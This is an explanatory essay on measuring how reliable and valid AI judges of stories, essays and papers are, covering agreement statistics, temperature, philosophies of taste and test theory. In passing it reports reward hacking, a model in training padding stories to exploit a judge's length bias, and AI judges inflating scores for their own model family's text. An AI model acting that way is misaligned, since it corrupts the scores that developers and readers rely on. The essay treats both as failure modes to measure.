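# Measuring the reliability of AI judgments of taste and quality

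## The problem and the basic measures

An AI judge is a language model or other AI system that scores, ranks or chooses between works. If the work is a sum or computer code, people can check the verdict against the correct result, but stories, poems, essays, pictures and research papers have no correct result. This makes AI judges of quality hard to test, because people ordinarily test a measuring instrument on things whose size or weight they already know.

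Suppose a language model gives a short story 8 out of 10. On a second run, the same model gives it 7. Another model gives it 6, and an editor would not publish it. These disagreements don't show that 8 was wrong, because no one has a true score to compare it with.

AI judges already grade creative writing in bulk. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) on which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. Seven language models then graded each story on sixteen questions about qualities such as plot, atmosphere and originality, and a model's published result was its mean grade on a scale from 0 to 10. By August 2025 the leaderboard covered 50 models, or about 175,000 gradings if every grader read every story.

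Developers also train models on AI judgments. A judge scores a model's drafts, and training pushes the model towards drafts that score well. Researchers call such judges reward models. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained them on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. In education, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) lists essay assessment among the tasks where studies report a meaningful match between model and human scores, at least when the criteria are explicit. Language models also write reviews of research papers. The harm a bad judge does depends heavily on the use. On a benchmark it misranks some models, but in training its mistakes can affect everything the trained model writes.

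### How an AI judge works

Most AI judges are general-purpose models that have not been specially prepared for judging. The user writes a prompt that contains the work, a rubric (a list of criteria, often with a description of what each score means) and instructions for the form of the answer. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, set out the main options, following an earlier survey. The judge can receive one work at a time, a pair or a list, with or without a reference work for comparison. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

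In *LLM Review*, a typical example, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score science-fiction stories of about 300 words from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including speculative logic and character depth. They had it score each story three times and averaged the results. A 5 means highly creative writing of good quality, and a 0 means "potential plagiarism with poor quality". Each score therefore combines originality and craft, so it isn't obvious what score a competent imitation should get.

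An AI judge is a model together with a prompt and a scale, and a finding about one combination may not hold for another. SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries, includes human ratings of "fluency", which annotators gave on a scale from 1 to 5 with five summaries side by side. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the prompts that later studies used to get fluency scores for the same summaries from AI judges. Some asked for a score from 1 to 3, others from 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and the judges saw summaries singly or in pairs. One prompt labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

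The biggest choice is whether the judge scores works or compares them. Scoring requires a steady standard across thousands of works seen one at a time, while comparing only requires the judge to say which of two works is better. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* calls this a relatively easier task for judge models. EQ-Bench now turns an AI judge's pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and the story benchmark with the seven graders has also replaced its 0–10 scores with pairwise comparison. The resulting ratings are relative, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the pool, even if its stories stay the same. A comparison also can't show whether either story is any good, and it adds a source of error because the order of the stories in the prompt can affect the judgment.

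### Three questions about a judge

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should not affect it. Validity is how well it captures what people use it to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues, drawing on measurement theory in the social sciences, link each to a different kind of error. Random error scatters results from one attempt to the next and reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them in the same direction each time and reduces validity. Averaging three runs, as in the science-fiction study, reduces random error but not systematic error.

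There are three separate questions about an AI judge. The first is whether its judgments agree with each other when it is given the same work again, which is called test-retest reliability. The second is whether they agree with those of other judges, human or artificial, which is called inter-rater reliability. The third is whether they measure quality.

A judge can be perfectly consistent without measuring quality. One that awards a point for every fifty words, up to ten, would give a 400-word story 8 today and 8 next year. Two copies of it, or two judges from different companies with the same rule, would agree on every story. Such a judge would get perfect marks on the first two questions, consistency with itself and agreement with other judges, while measuring only length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, make the same point with a judge that always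 picks whichever answer comes first and would therefore earn a perfect test-retest score. Real judges can fail in ways that are harder to notice.

People often measure whether a judge agrees with others, then report the result as if it showed whether the judge is right about quality. The usual vocabulary makes this easy. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, explain that statisticians call agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater, when no gold standard exists, "reliability". The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the only difference is whether the other party deserves to count as the standard. *iRULER* (2026) checks AI essay scores against the average of two expert English tutors' scores and calls that average the ground truth, meaning an answer known to be right. The *LitBench* abstract reports "agreement"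 with human preferences for an off-the-shelf judge and "accuracy" for the paper's own models, although both figures count matches with what people on Reddit liked.

Human readers may well be the best standard available, but an AI judge's agreement with them is only as informative as their own judgments. Chehbouni and colleagues describe decades of human evaluation with vague instructions and criteria that annotators understood in different ways. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that anyone choosing a judge should measure accuracy against ground truth rather than use agreement statistics. That is good advice where ground truth exists, but stories and pictures have none, so the field relies heavily on agreement statistics.

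### Measures of agreement

The simplest statistic is the share of works on which two judges give the same verdict. It overstates the reliability of judges who both favor one verdict regardless of the work. For example, two judges who each pass 90% of stories at random will agree on 82% of them on average.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

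Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree by luck alone, given how often each judge gives each rating. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Two judges who agree on 170 of 200 stories have an agreement rate of 85%. If each judge passes half the stories, they would both pass a story by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both fail it with probability 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each judge instead passes 90% of the stories, the two probabilities are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

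| | Both pass | Only one passes | Both fail | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge passes 50% | 85 | 30 | 85 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Each judge passes 90% | 165 | 30 | 5 | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

The column for double failures explains the drop. In the second case, each judge fails 20 stories, but they have only 5 in common. An editor using the judges to weed out bad submissions would get two largely different lists.

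Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this behaviour is a virtue. Shankar and Bangdiwala give an extreme case in which two raters each say yes to 95 items in 100 and agree on 90, yet kappa is −0.05. Some researchers prefer alternatives that react less to lopsided verdicts. One is PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus one and equals 0.70 in both rows of the table. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement and PABAK among other figures. When the aim is to tell good work from bad, though, the low kappa in the second row seems worth knowing. It is safest to report kappa along with the raw agreement and the share of works each judge passes.

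Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only when they cover the same cases. Norman and colleagues calculated both for 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, and kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. They report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance probably can't explain so large a gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were used equally often. Their raw figure excludes pairs that the human judges called ties, but their kappa apparently includes them.

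Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike, which works well for pass-or-fail verdicts but poorly for a ten-point scale. Weighted kappa penalizes large gaps more than small ones. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so scores of 8 and 2 receive 36 times the penalty of scores of 8 and 7.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of judges, missing ratings and ordered scales, so researchers often use it for panels. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), for example, reports an alpha of 0.586 for five AI judges who rated the quality of 950 texts from 1 to 5.

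The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. Its two main versions measure consistency and absolute agreement, and they can give very different results. For example, one judge might give three stories 4, 6 and 8, while a harsher judge gives them 1, 3 and 5. The consistency version excludes the steady three-point difference and gives a perfect 1, while the absolute-agreement version includes it and gives about 0.47. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a consistency figure above the absolute one is a sign of systematic error. In judging, that error is often severity, a judge's steady tendency to score lower than others.

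Researchers often use verbal labels for ICC values. The *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* reports a guideline by Koo and Li that calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. By that standard, the science-fiction judge's absolute-agreement ICCs of 0.58 to 0.65 against the average of nine student readers were moderate. The bands come from clinical measurement and were not based on the reliability that a literary prize or a training run needs. An ICC also depends on the works being judged. The same judge will tend to get a lower ICC on a shortlist of stories of similar quality than on a set that varies widely.

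Rank correlation measures only how well two judges agree on order. The harsh judge and the lenient one put the three stories in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Spearman's version correlates the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.30, with no ties, means they order 65% of pairs the same way. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a form of tau that allows for ties to compare AI and human scores for stories by human writers. Getting the order right is enough to pick a winner, but applying a pass mark also requires the right level, and the harsh judge would fail stories that deserve to pass.

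### Sampling temperature

Test-retest figures for an AI judge depend on temperature, a setting that human judges don't have. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other positive temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token.

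A judge that puts a probability of 0.6 on "8" and 0.4 on "7" returns 8 in 60% of runs at temperature 1, and two runs match only 52% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of an 8 rises to about 0.69. At temperature 0, the judge returns 8 on practically every run and looks perfectly reliable, even though its underlying split between 7 and 8 hasn't changed. Temperature can have a larger effect when the judge writes out its reasoning before it scores, because an early random draw may send the whole argument in a different direction.

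A test-retest figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it. Norman and colleagues, who ran their own tests at temperature 0, cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict again more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Some recent models don't let users change the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's model no longer supports, and the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many companies, describes a similar limit for Claude Fable 5.1. Researchers who use these models as judges can't lower the temperature to suppress variation in the judgments, so they have to measure it or average over it.

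### Consistency in place of an answer key

Consistency tests are useful for judgments of taste because they can expose errors without an answer key. One test repeats the same question. Another changes something about the presentation that should make no difference, such as the author's name or the order of two stories. A judge has framing invariance if its verdict stays the same after such a change. If a judge gives a story 8 under one author's name and 5 under another's, at least one of those scores is wrong as a measure of the story.

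The judge that counts words would pass every one of these tests, and so would a judge that gave everything an 8. To catch them, we have to test for responsiveness, which means checking that the verdict changes when the quality does. This requires at least some cases where people can confidently say that one version is better than another, such as a story before and after someone has shuffled its paragraphs. Those known comparisons are already a small part of the answer key. How much of the key do we need, or can repeatability and indifference to framing replace it?

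## What could make a judgment of taste correct

How much of an answer key we need to check a judge of stories depends on what would make its scores correct. A bathroom scale is accurate if it shows a person's weight, but it is less clear what a story's score of 8 out of 10 should match. It could be the verdict of the best critics, one reader's own taste, the consensus of today's experts, or a later event such as publication. The choice matters because a disagreement between two judges can prove that at least one is wrong under some of these standards but not others.

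### Hume's true critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume starts from two common opinions that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem can all be right. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume thinks anyone who ranked the poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would be as wrong as someone who called a molehill as high as a mountain.

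Hume argues that beauty is a feeling, but that certain qualities in works are naturally fitted to cause it. Most people miss some of those qualities, or something interferes with their response. The standard of taste is therefore the joint verdict of a few "true judges", who have five traits: good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Two of these traits resemble properties that researchers can test in an AI judge. Freedom from prejudice is a kind of framing invariance, and delicacy, which means reacting to small differences in the work, is a demanding form of responsiveness.

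Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one objects to a hint of leather and the other to a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Both kinsmen were right, although they named different flaws and everyone else agreed that they were wrong.

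Researchers can test a judge by planting a flaw, such as a contradiction in a good story, and checking whether the judge's score drops. The flaw serves the same purpose as the key on a leather thong in Hume's story, which was found in the cask and confirmed that the wine tasted of leather. But Sverdlik (1986), in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality*, points out that finding the key doesn't show that leather makes wine worse, since a drinker could admit the taste and call it interesting. On Sverdlik's reading, critics settle disputes by appealing to a principle that both sides already accept, such as that a metallic taste spoils wine. Either side can then withdraw the principle, as happened when Shakespeare ignored the dramatic unities associated with Aristotle. A planted flaw therefore tests whether a judge notices it, but tests the judge's valuation only if everyone agreed beforehand that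 it was a flaw.

Hume says a critic should read a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. A verdict that changes on the second reading may have improved, although a test-retest statistic would count the change as unreliability. He also accepts some differences in taste as blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can determine which preference is right.

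Even apart from such cases, true judges might not agree. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (Aesthetics Today, 2016) contrasts the philosopher Malcolm Budd, who sees no reason to expect agreement, with James Shelley, who claims that true judges never disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* traces the dispute to two readings of Hume's essay. Shelley takes true judges to be ideal critics, in which case no actual panel can provide the standard. On the other reading, they are real people with preferences they can't escape, and the standard doesn't settle cases where they disagree. Hume seems to mean real people, since he calls them rare but easy to recognise in society.

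### Is the standard circular?

To use the standard, someone has to tell true judges from pretenders. Hume raises this problem and answers that it is a question of fact that people can argue about with evidence. Critics of the essay have long suspected that his reasoning is circular. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the best-known version of the charge, by Peter Kivy: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. Anyone who checks an AI judge against experts chosen because they recognise good writing faces the same circularity.

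Kivy thought that most of the circle could be broken, because people show good sense and freedom from prejudice in matters unrelated to art. He hoped to infer delicacy from a person's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor doubts that inference, because someone who feels the events of life strongly may still notice little in a painting. Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle only stops us from identifying true judges, whose verdicts could still make works good. That is logically possible, but we couldn't use such a standard and would have no reason to believe in it. James Noxon accepted the circle as an accurate account of history, in which connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their standing by appreciating them. His account explains how reputations form, but it doesn't justify ranking one person's taste above another's.

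Windsor's own reply to the circularity starts with works that have pleased people across centuries and countries. Homer, for example, was admired in ancient Athens and Rome, and still in Paris and London in Hume's day. People can draw rules of art from such works, and they can recognise a delicate judge as someone who sees where a work follows or breaks a rule that others accept. In Windsor's example, Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, a disciple's receding hand is too large, and a viewer who notices this without help has shown some delicacy. Judges who pass many tests of this kind can then assess works whose lasting appeal is not yet known.

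People calibrate instruments this way, testing them on settled cases and then trusting them on new ones. It is the most useful of the replies for checking an AI judge, but language models create a difficulty that Hume didn't have. A model that ranks Milton above Ogilby may only be repeating critics, without any regard to the poems, and the works with the most secure reputations are the ones most likely to be discussed in its training data. Chehbouni and colleagues raise a similar worry about public benchmarks, which models may have memorised before researchers use them to validate AI judges. Unpublished stories would avoid the problem, but they have no long-standing reputation to check a model's judgments against.

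Calibration also assumes that better judges come steadily closer to the truth. Sverdlik doubts this, since a little more familiarity with classical music may turn a listener against Tchaikovsky altogether. Settled judgments can also reverse over time. Hume also considered Addison far superior to Bunyan, but Bunyan's reputation later rose. Someone also has to decide how much delicacy or practice is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that recent commentators tend to see this regress, rather than the circle, as the main problem.

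### Kant: a claim on everyone that no one can prove

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguishes liking something from judging it beautiful. A man who calls Canary wine agreeable should accept the correction that it is agreeable to him. But if he calls a poem beautiful, it would be ridiculous to add "for me", because he is claiming everyone's assent. He demands that others agree even if he knows that most of them won't, and he will think that those who disagree lack taste.

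Nothing outside the person's own response can prove such a claim. Kant imagines hearing that a poem he dislikes satisfies all the rules of the famous critics, and he would sooner conclude that the rules are wrong. A hundred people praising a poem may make a reader doubt his own judgment, but they can't convince him that it is mistaken. A young poet who thinks his work is good keeps that opinion even when the public and his friends disagree, and he changes his mind only years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment. Kant concludes that there can be no science of the beautiful, because a science would settle by proof whether something is beautiful.

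Kant's distinction between free and dependent beauty limits how far the objection to rules applies to AI judges that use rubrics. Flowers and wallpaper patterns have free beauty, which we judge without any idea of what the thing ought to be. A church has dependent beauty, which we judge partly by what a church ought to be, so an ornament that pleases the eye can still be wrong for it. Essays and research papers are more like churches, because they have purposes and a rubric can state what those purposes require. A rubric for poems is harder to defend, since a poem can succeed through a quality the rubric's author never thought to list.

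For Kant, a judgment of taste also has to rest on the judge's own pleasure, not on other people's verdicts. A reward model trained on human preferences learns from such verdicts. Its scores are therefore closer to forecasts of what people will like than to judgments of taste in his sense. Forecasts are easier to test, because researchers can compare them with what people later choose.

On one account of taste, people who praise a poem claim that everyone should agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) defends the core of this account, that some judgments are better than others and that the majority can be wrong. It also discusses survey research by Cova and Pain (2012), who used participants' answers about correctness to challenge the account. The entry replies that people describe their own practice badly, and that professed relativists still treat some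 music as better than other music. That seems a fair point about questionnaires, but the argument then depends on how people behave when they disagree about books and music, which philosophers can't establish from introspection either.

### Faultless disagreement

Relativists take the Canary wine as the model for all judgments of taste. Suppose Ana calls a story good and Ben says it isn't. If each is only reporting whether they like it, they don't disagree, any more than two people disagree when one is hungry and the other is not. Yet Ana and Ben seem to be arguing about the same thing. The philosopher Max Kölbel argued in 2004 that such cases are faultless disagreements, in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. On his account they dispute a single claim, but its truth is relative to a perspective. Each ought to believe what is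 true from their own perspective, and both can do so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that relativists put their own judgments beyond criticism, because if no judgment is better than another, they can never be wrong. This objection works against crude relativism but not against Kölbel's version, which allows for error. If Ana dislikes a story because she read it with a headache, or because she dislikes the author, she may be wrong by her own standards. The problem with Kölbel's view is that someone whose perspective truly favours Ogilby over Milton has made no mistake, whereas Hume thought that even calling the two equal was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. Hume does allow faultless disagreement, but only when it comes from age, temperament or the customs of a country.

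If Kölbel is right about stories, the two kinds of reliability mean different things. Ana's disagreement with Ben is no evidence that either is wrong, but if she rates the story differently next week, that might be evidence of a mistake. Averaging their scores estimates how popular the story is, which may be useful, but doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth about it. Studies in which people rate the same things twice can show how much of their stable taste is shared. On this view, an AI judge's score of 8 is incomplete until someone says whose taste it represents. Chehbouni and colleagues make a related point about contested tasks such as labelling hate speech, where AI judges tend to agree with each other more than people do. Replacing people with AI judges can therefore improve the agreement statistic while hiding real differences of opinion.

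### Agreement as the definition of quality

Another approach is to let experts define quality. The consensual assessment technique, which psychologists use to score creativity, comes close to this. It counts a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges, working independently, agree that it is. If quality consists of expert agreement, then inter-rater reliability among experts is validity by definition. The experts could not all be wrong, just as the speakers of a language could not all be wrong about what a word means.

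Defining a correct judgment as one that agrees with a panel of experts gives researchers a target they can measure now. It also explains how a single judge can be wrong, which is by departing from the panel. But it cannot explain how the panel itself could be wrong, and expert panels sometimes look badly wrong in retrospect.

Caravaggio's changing reputation suggests that expert agreement doesn't make a painting good. He fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century, and the art world rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. Windsor notes that historians often trace the decline to personal attacks by Giovanni Baglione, a rival painter who wrote his biography, and credit the rediscovery to the critic Roberto Longhi. If expert agreement made the paintings good, they became worse after Caravaggio's death and better again some 250 years later, though the paintings themselves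 hadn't changed. Longhi would also have been mistaken when he first praised them, and would have become correct by persuading his colleagues. It's far more natural to say that he saw something the others had missed.

A defender could count later experts as part of the panel. Caravaggio's work then counts as good, but the view becomes a version of Hume's, and no panel available today can settle whether a work is good. Or the defender could say that agreement determines only what is good by the standards of a period. This is consistent, and may be all that an editor filling next month's issue wants. But a high agreement figure then measures current taste, including its prejudices.

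The same objection applies to panels of AI judges. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges inflated the scores of text written by models in their own family. A panel of closely related judges could agree almost perfectly on the inflated scores, and if quality were defined as agreement, those scores would be correct.

### Validating a use of scores

Psychologists and education researchers faced this problem when measuring intelligence, anxiety and writing ability, which also have no answer key. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to test a measure without a criterion to compare it with. They called the quality being measured a construct, meaning an attribute that people infer from what they observe. A theory connects the construct to other things, and each connection gives a prediction that researchers can check.

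The tests of framing invariance and responsiveness check predictions of this kind about the quality of stories. A theory might also predict that scores usually rise between a writer's first draft and the edited version, and that they correlate only weakly with length among published stories. No single result proves the scores valid, and a failed prediction may mean that the theory is wrong rather than the judge. Still, the judge that counts words would fail several of these checks.

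In 1989, Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity to cover the conclusions and decisions people base on scores, and their consequences. He named two main threats to validity. Scores can leave out part of the construct, as when a rubric for stories omits humour, or they can reflect something irrelevant, such as length.

Michael Kane then gave the most practical advice, which is to state what the scores are for, write out every inference between the work and the decision, and look for evidence for each. For example, a magazine that plans to choose stories with an AI judge assumes that a score reflects the rubric, that another run would give a similar score, that high scores go to stories its editors would admire, and that choosing by score makes a better magazine than the current method does. Test-retest reliability supports only the second assumption. On Kane's account, people validate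 a particular use of scores, so a score can't be valid in general.

A score can be correct by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose a judge trained on readers' votes gives a 9 to a ghost story with a surprise ending. Readers on a forum love it, as the score predicted. A magazine editor who has seen the same twist in forty submissions that month rejects it and buys a stranger story that the judge gave a 6. Thirty years later, anthologists reprint neither and choose a third story that the voters and the editor both ignored. Even if the judge gave the first story a 9 on every run, that score correctly predicted only the readers' response, not the editor's decision or which story would last. A single case proves little, but the same pattern across several hundred stories would show that the judge is valid for ranking stories on the forum and invalid for choosing stories for the magazine.

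Chehbouni and colleagues apply this tradition to AI judges, using a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that separates four levels: everything people might mean by a concept, the definition a researcher adopts, the scoring procedure, and the scores. With stories, much can go wrong before a judge reads anything. A researcher may define quality as creativity, reduce creativity to five items on a rubric, and then reduce the rubric to one sentence in a prompt.

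Chehbouni and colleagues also adopt an existing list of seven aspects of validity and find that research on AI judges relies heavily on just one, convergent validity. A measure has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of an established measure of the same thing, which here means human ratings. This evidence is only as good as those ratings. They also cite work by Elangovan and colleagues in which uncertainty among the human raters could make an AI judge's correlation with them look artificially high.

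Other aspects of validity get less attention. Discriminant validity requires a measure to distinguish between different qualities, but studies have found AI judges confusing fluency with relevance. Judges that explain their scores gain face validity, meaning that their results look plausible, although the studies of explanations that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed had not checked whether the explanations reflected how the judge reached its score. Predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict other outcomes of interest, suffers when developers tune models to get high scores from the judge.

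*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that collects other people's experiments, and its three main cases are summaries, data annotation and safety. Its argument is probably stronger for fiction and art, because a researcher who doubts a fluency score can at least count the grammatical errors but has no comparable way to check a story's originality.

The possible targets differ in what could show a judge to be wrong:

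| Target | What counts as an error | Data that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint verdict of qualified critics over time | Departing from the verdict that such critics reach across periods and cultures | Lasting reputation, usually decades later; missed details that all sides accept as flaws |
| A claim on everyone's assent | Judging by something other than one's own response to the work, such as fashion or a famous name | Nothing conclusive; a score that moves with the author's name shows interference |
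| One person's own taste | A verdict that doesn't fit that person's own standards | The same person's repeated ratings, under different conditions |
| Agreement of current experts | Departing from the panel | Independent expert ratings; nothing can show that the whole panel is wrong |
| A stated use, such as predicting readers' votes or editors' choices | A wrong prediction or a worse decision | Votes, acceptances or reprints that played no part in building the judge |

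## What repetition and agreement can prove in theory

Whichever of these targets people choose, their evidence is usually several scores from one judge or scores from several judges. Since the nineteenth century, statisticians have asked what such scores can show, and essay marking was one of their first examples. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the average judgment of competent critics as the true judgment of an essay, and each critic's departure from that average as an error.

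### True scores and errors

Edgeworth's proposal became the basic equation of classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error:

observed score = true score + error

Nobody can observe either term on the right, so the theory has to define them. As Brennan (2021) explains, most treatments define the true score as the expected score over replications of the measurement, which makes the average error zero. If an AI judge gives a story 8 on 60% of runs and 7 on the other 40%, the story's true score for that judge is 7.6.

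The name "true score" is misleading, because a story can have a true score of 7.6 without deserving it. If a judge always adds two points to stories set in space, those points are part of the true score, since averaging repeated scores doesn't remove them.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

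Reliability can be measured by running a judge twice on the same items. Both runs contain the same true scores, and if their errors are unrelated, only the true scores make the results rise and fall together. The correlation between the runs then equals the reliability.

### The ceiling on a correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how measurement error weakens a correlation, a result that Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, counts among the origins of the theory. Suppose an AI judge and a human reviewer score the same papers, and their errors are unrelated. The errors add nothing to the covariance of the two sets of scores, but they do make each set more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

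observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The correlation between two judges' true scores can't be higher than 1, so the correlation between their observed scores can't be higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If an AI judge has a retest reliability of 0.95 and a single human reviewer has a reliability of 0.34, a figure from research on peer review, their observed correlation can't be higher than √(0.95 × 0.34), or about 0.57, even if both track exactly the same thing.

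A correlation of 0.50 might therefore be a good result. Dividing it by the ceiling gives 0.88, the estimated correlation without the noise. Schumacker repeats a warning in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this correction doesn't improve the measures or replace precise measurement. The corrected figure estimates agreement with the reviewers' true scores, meaning the average verdict of all the reviewers an editor might have asked. If reviewers as a group are prejudiced against some kind of paper, an AI judge can reach 0.88 by sharing that prejudice.

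The ceiling matters most when people compare an AI judge with "human-level" agreement. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses scores that 80 trained raters gave to second-language speech. For fluency, one rater's reliability was only 0.371, while the average of all 80 was almost free of noise. The formula predicts that a typical rater will correlate with that average at about 0.60, and the observed correlations for the ten criteria ranged from about 0.57 to 0.62. A program that reaches 0.80 therefore predicts the consensus better than a typical human rater does. The raters varied a lot, though, and the median rater reached 0.73.

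Ceilings are themselves estimates, and sometimes poor ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges that rate occupations, put the reliability of the human averages for occupations at 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. Given the interval around the underlying estimate, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. When the same ratings were averaged over whole families of occupations, their reliability was 0.731. The raters' reliability therefore depends on what their ratings are meant to distinguish.

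### A judge with a stable bias

Classical test theory counts a stable bias as part of the true score. To see what that hides, split the true score in two:

observed score = quality + bias + noise

Bias here means a preference that affects some works' scores more than others, such as a liking for long stories. Severity can be left out because it doesn't affect correlations. We assume for now that the three parts are unrelated. Retest reliability is then the share of the variance due to quality and bias, because both recur on the next run. The scores' correlation with quality is the square root of the share due to quality alone.

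| Variance from quality | Variance from bias | Variance from noise | Retest reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

A retest can't distinguish these three judges, however many works and runs it includes. Averaging unlimited runs would remove the noise, but it would raise the correlation in the second row only from 0.69 to 0.71. If a second AI judge had the same bias and the same amount of noise, the two would correlate at 0.95, which would look like independent confirmation.

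In this model, low reliability proves that a judge's scores can't track quality closely. Their correlation with quality can't exceed the square root of the reliability, so a judge with a reliability of 0.34 can't have a correlation above 0.58.

If bias is also correlated with quality, the judge looks better than it is. Suppose longer stories tend to be better, so that the quality and bias terms in the second row correlate at 0.5. The judge's correlation with quality rises to 0.85, because length now helps predict quality. If writers, or a model in training, then learn to pad their stories until length and quality are unrelated, the correlation drops back to 0.69. Retest reliability stays above 0.95 throughout.

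### What a changed verdict proves

Correlations describe a whole set of scores, but some conclusions follow from individual verdicts. Suppose an AI judge prefers one of two stories, then prefers the other when it sees the same pair in the opposite order. If one story really is better, exactly one of those verdicts is wrong.

Now let the judge flip on a share f of all pairs. Each flipped pair contributes one error in two verdicts, and each stable pair contributes either none or two. So:

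average error = f/2 + share of pairs on which the judge is wrong both times

If a judge flips on a fraction f of pairs, its average error rate is at least f/2. For example, if it judges 1,000 pairs twice each and flips on 300, at least 300 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong, or 15%, even if we can't tell which ones. The same reasoning works for scores. A judge that gives a story 8 under one author's name and 5 under another's is off by at least 1.5 points on average, whatever the right score is.

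A low flip rate does not guarantee a low error rate. The second term in the equation can be as large as 1 − f, so a judge that flips on 30% of pairs has an error rate between 15% and 85%. For a judge that never flips, the range is 0% to 100%. A flip test determines the error rate exactly only when the judge flips on every pair, in which case it is wrong half the time.

Even without an answer key, inconsistency proves that a judge has made an error, but a consistent judge may still be inaccurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result: a judge could combine any rate of holding steady under irrelevant changes with any rate of reacting to relevant ones. A judge that correctly ignores irrelevant changes may therefore still miss any share of the relevant ones.

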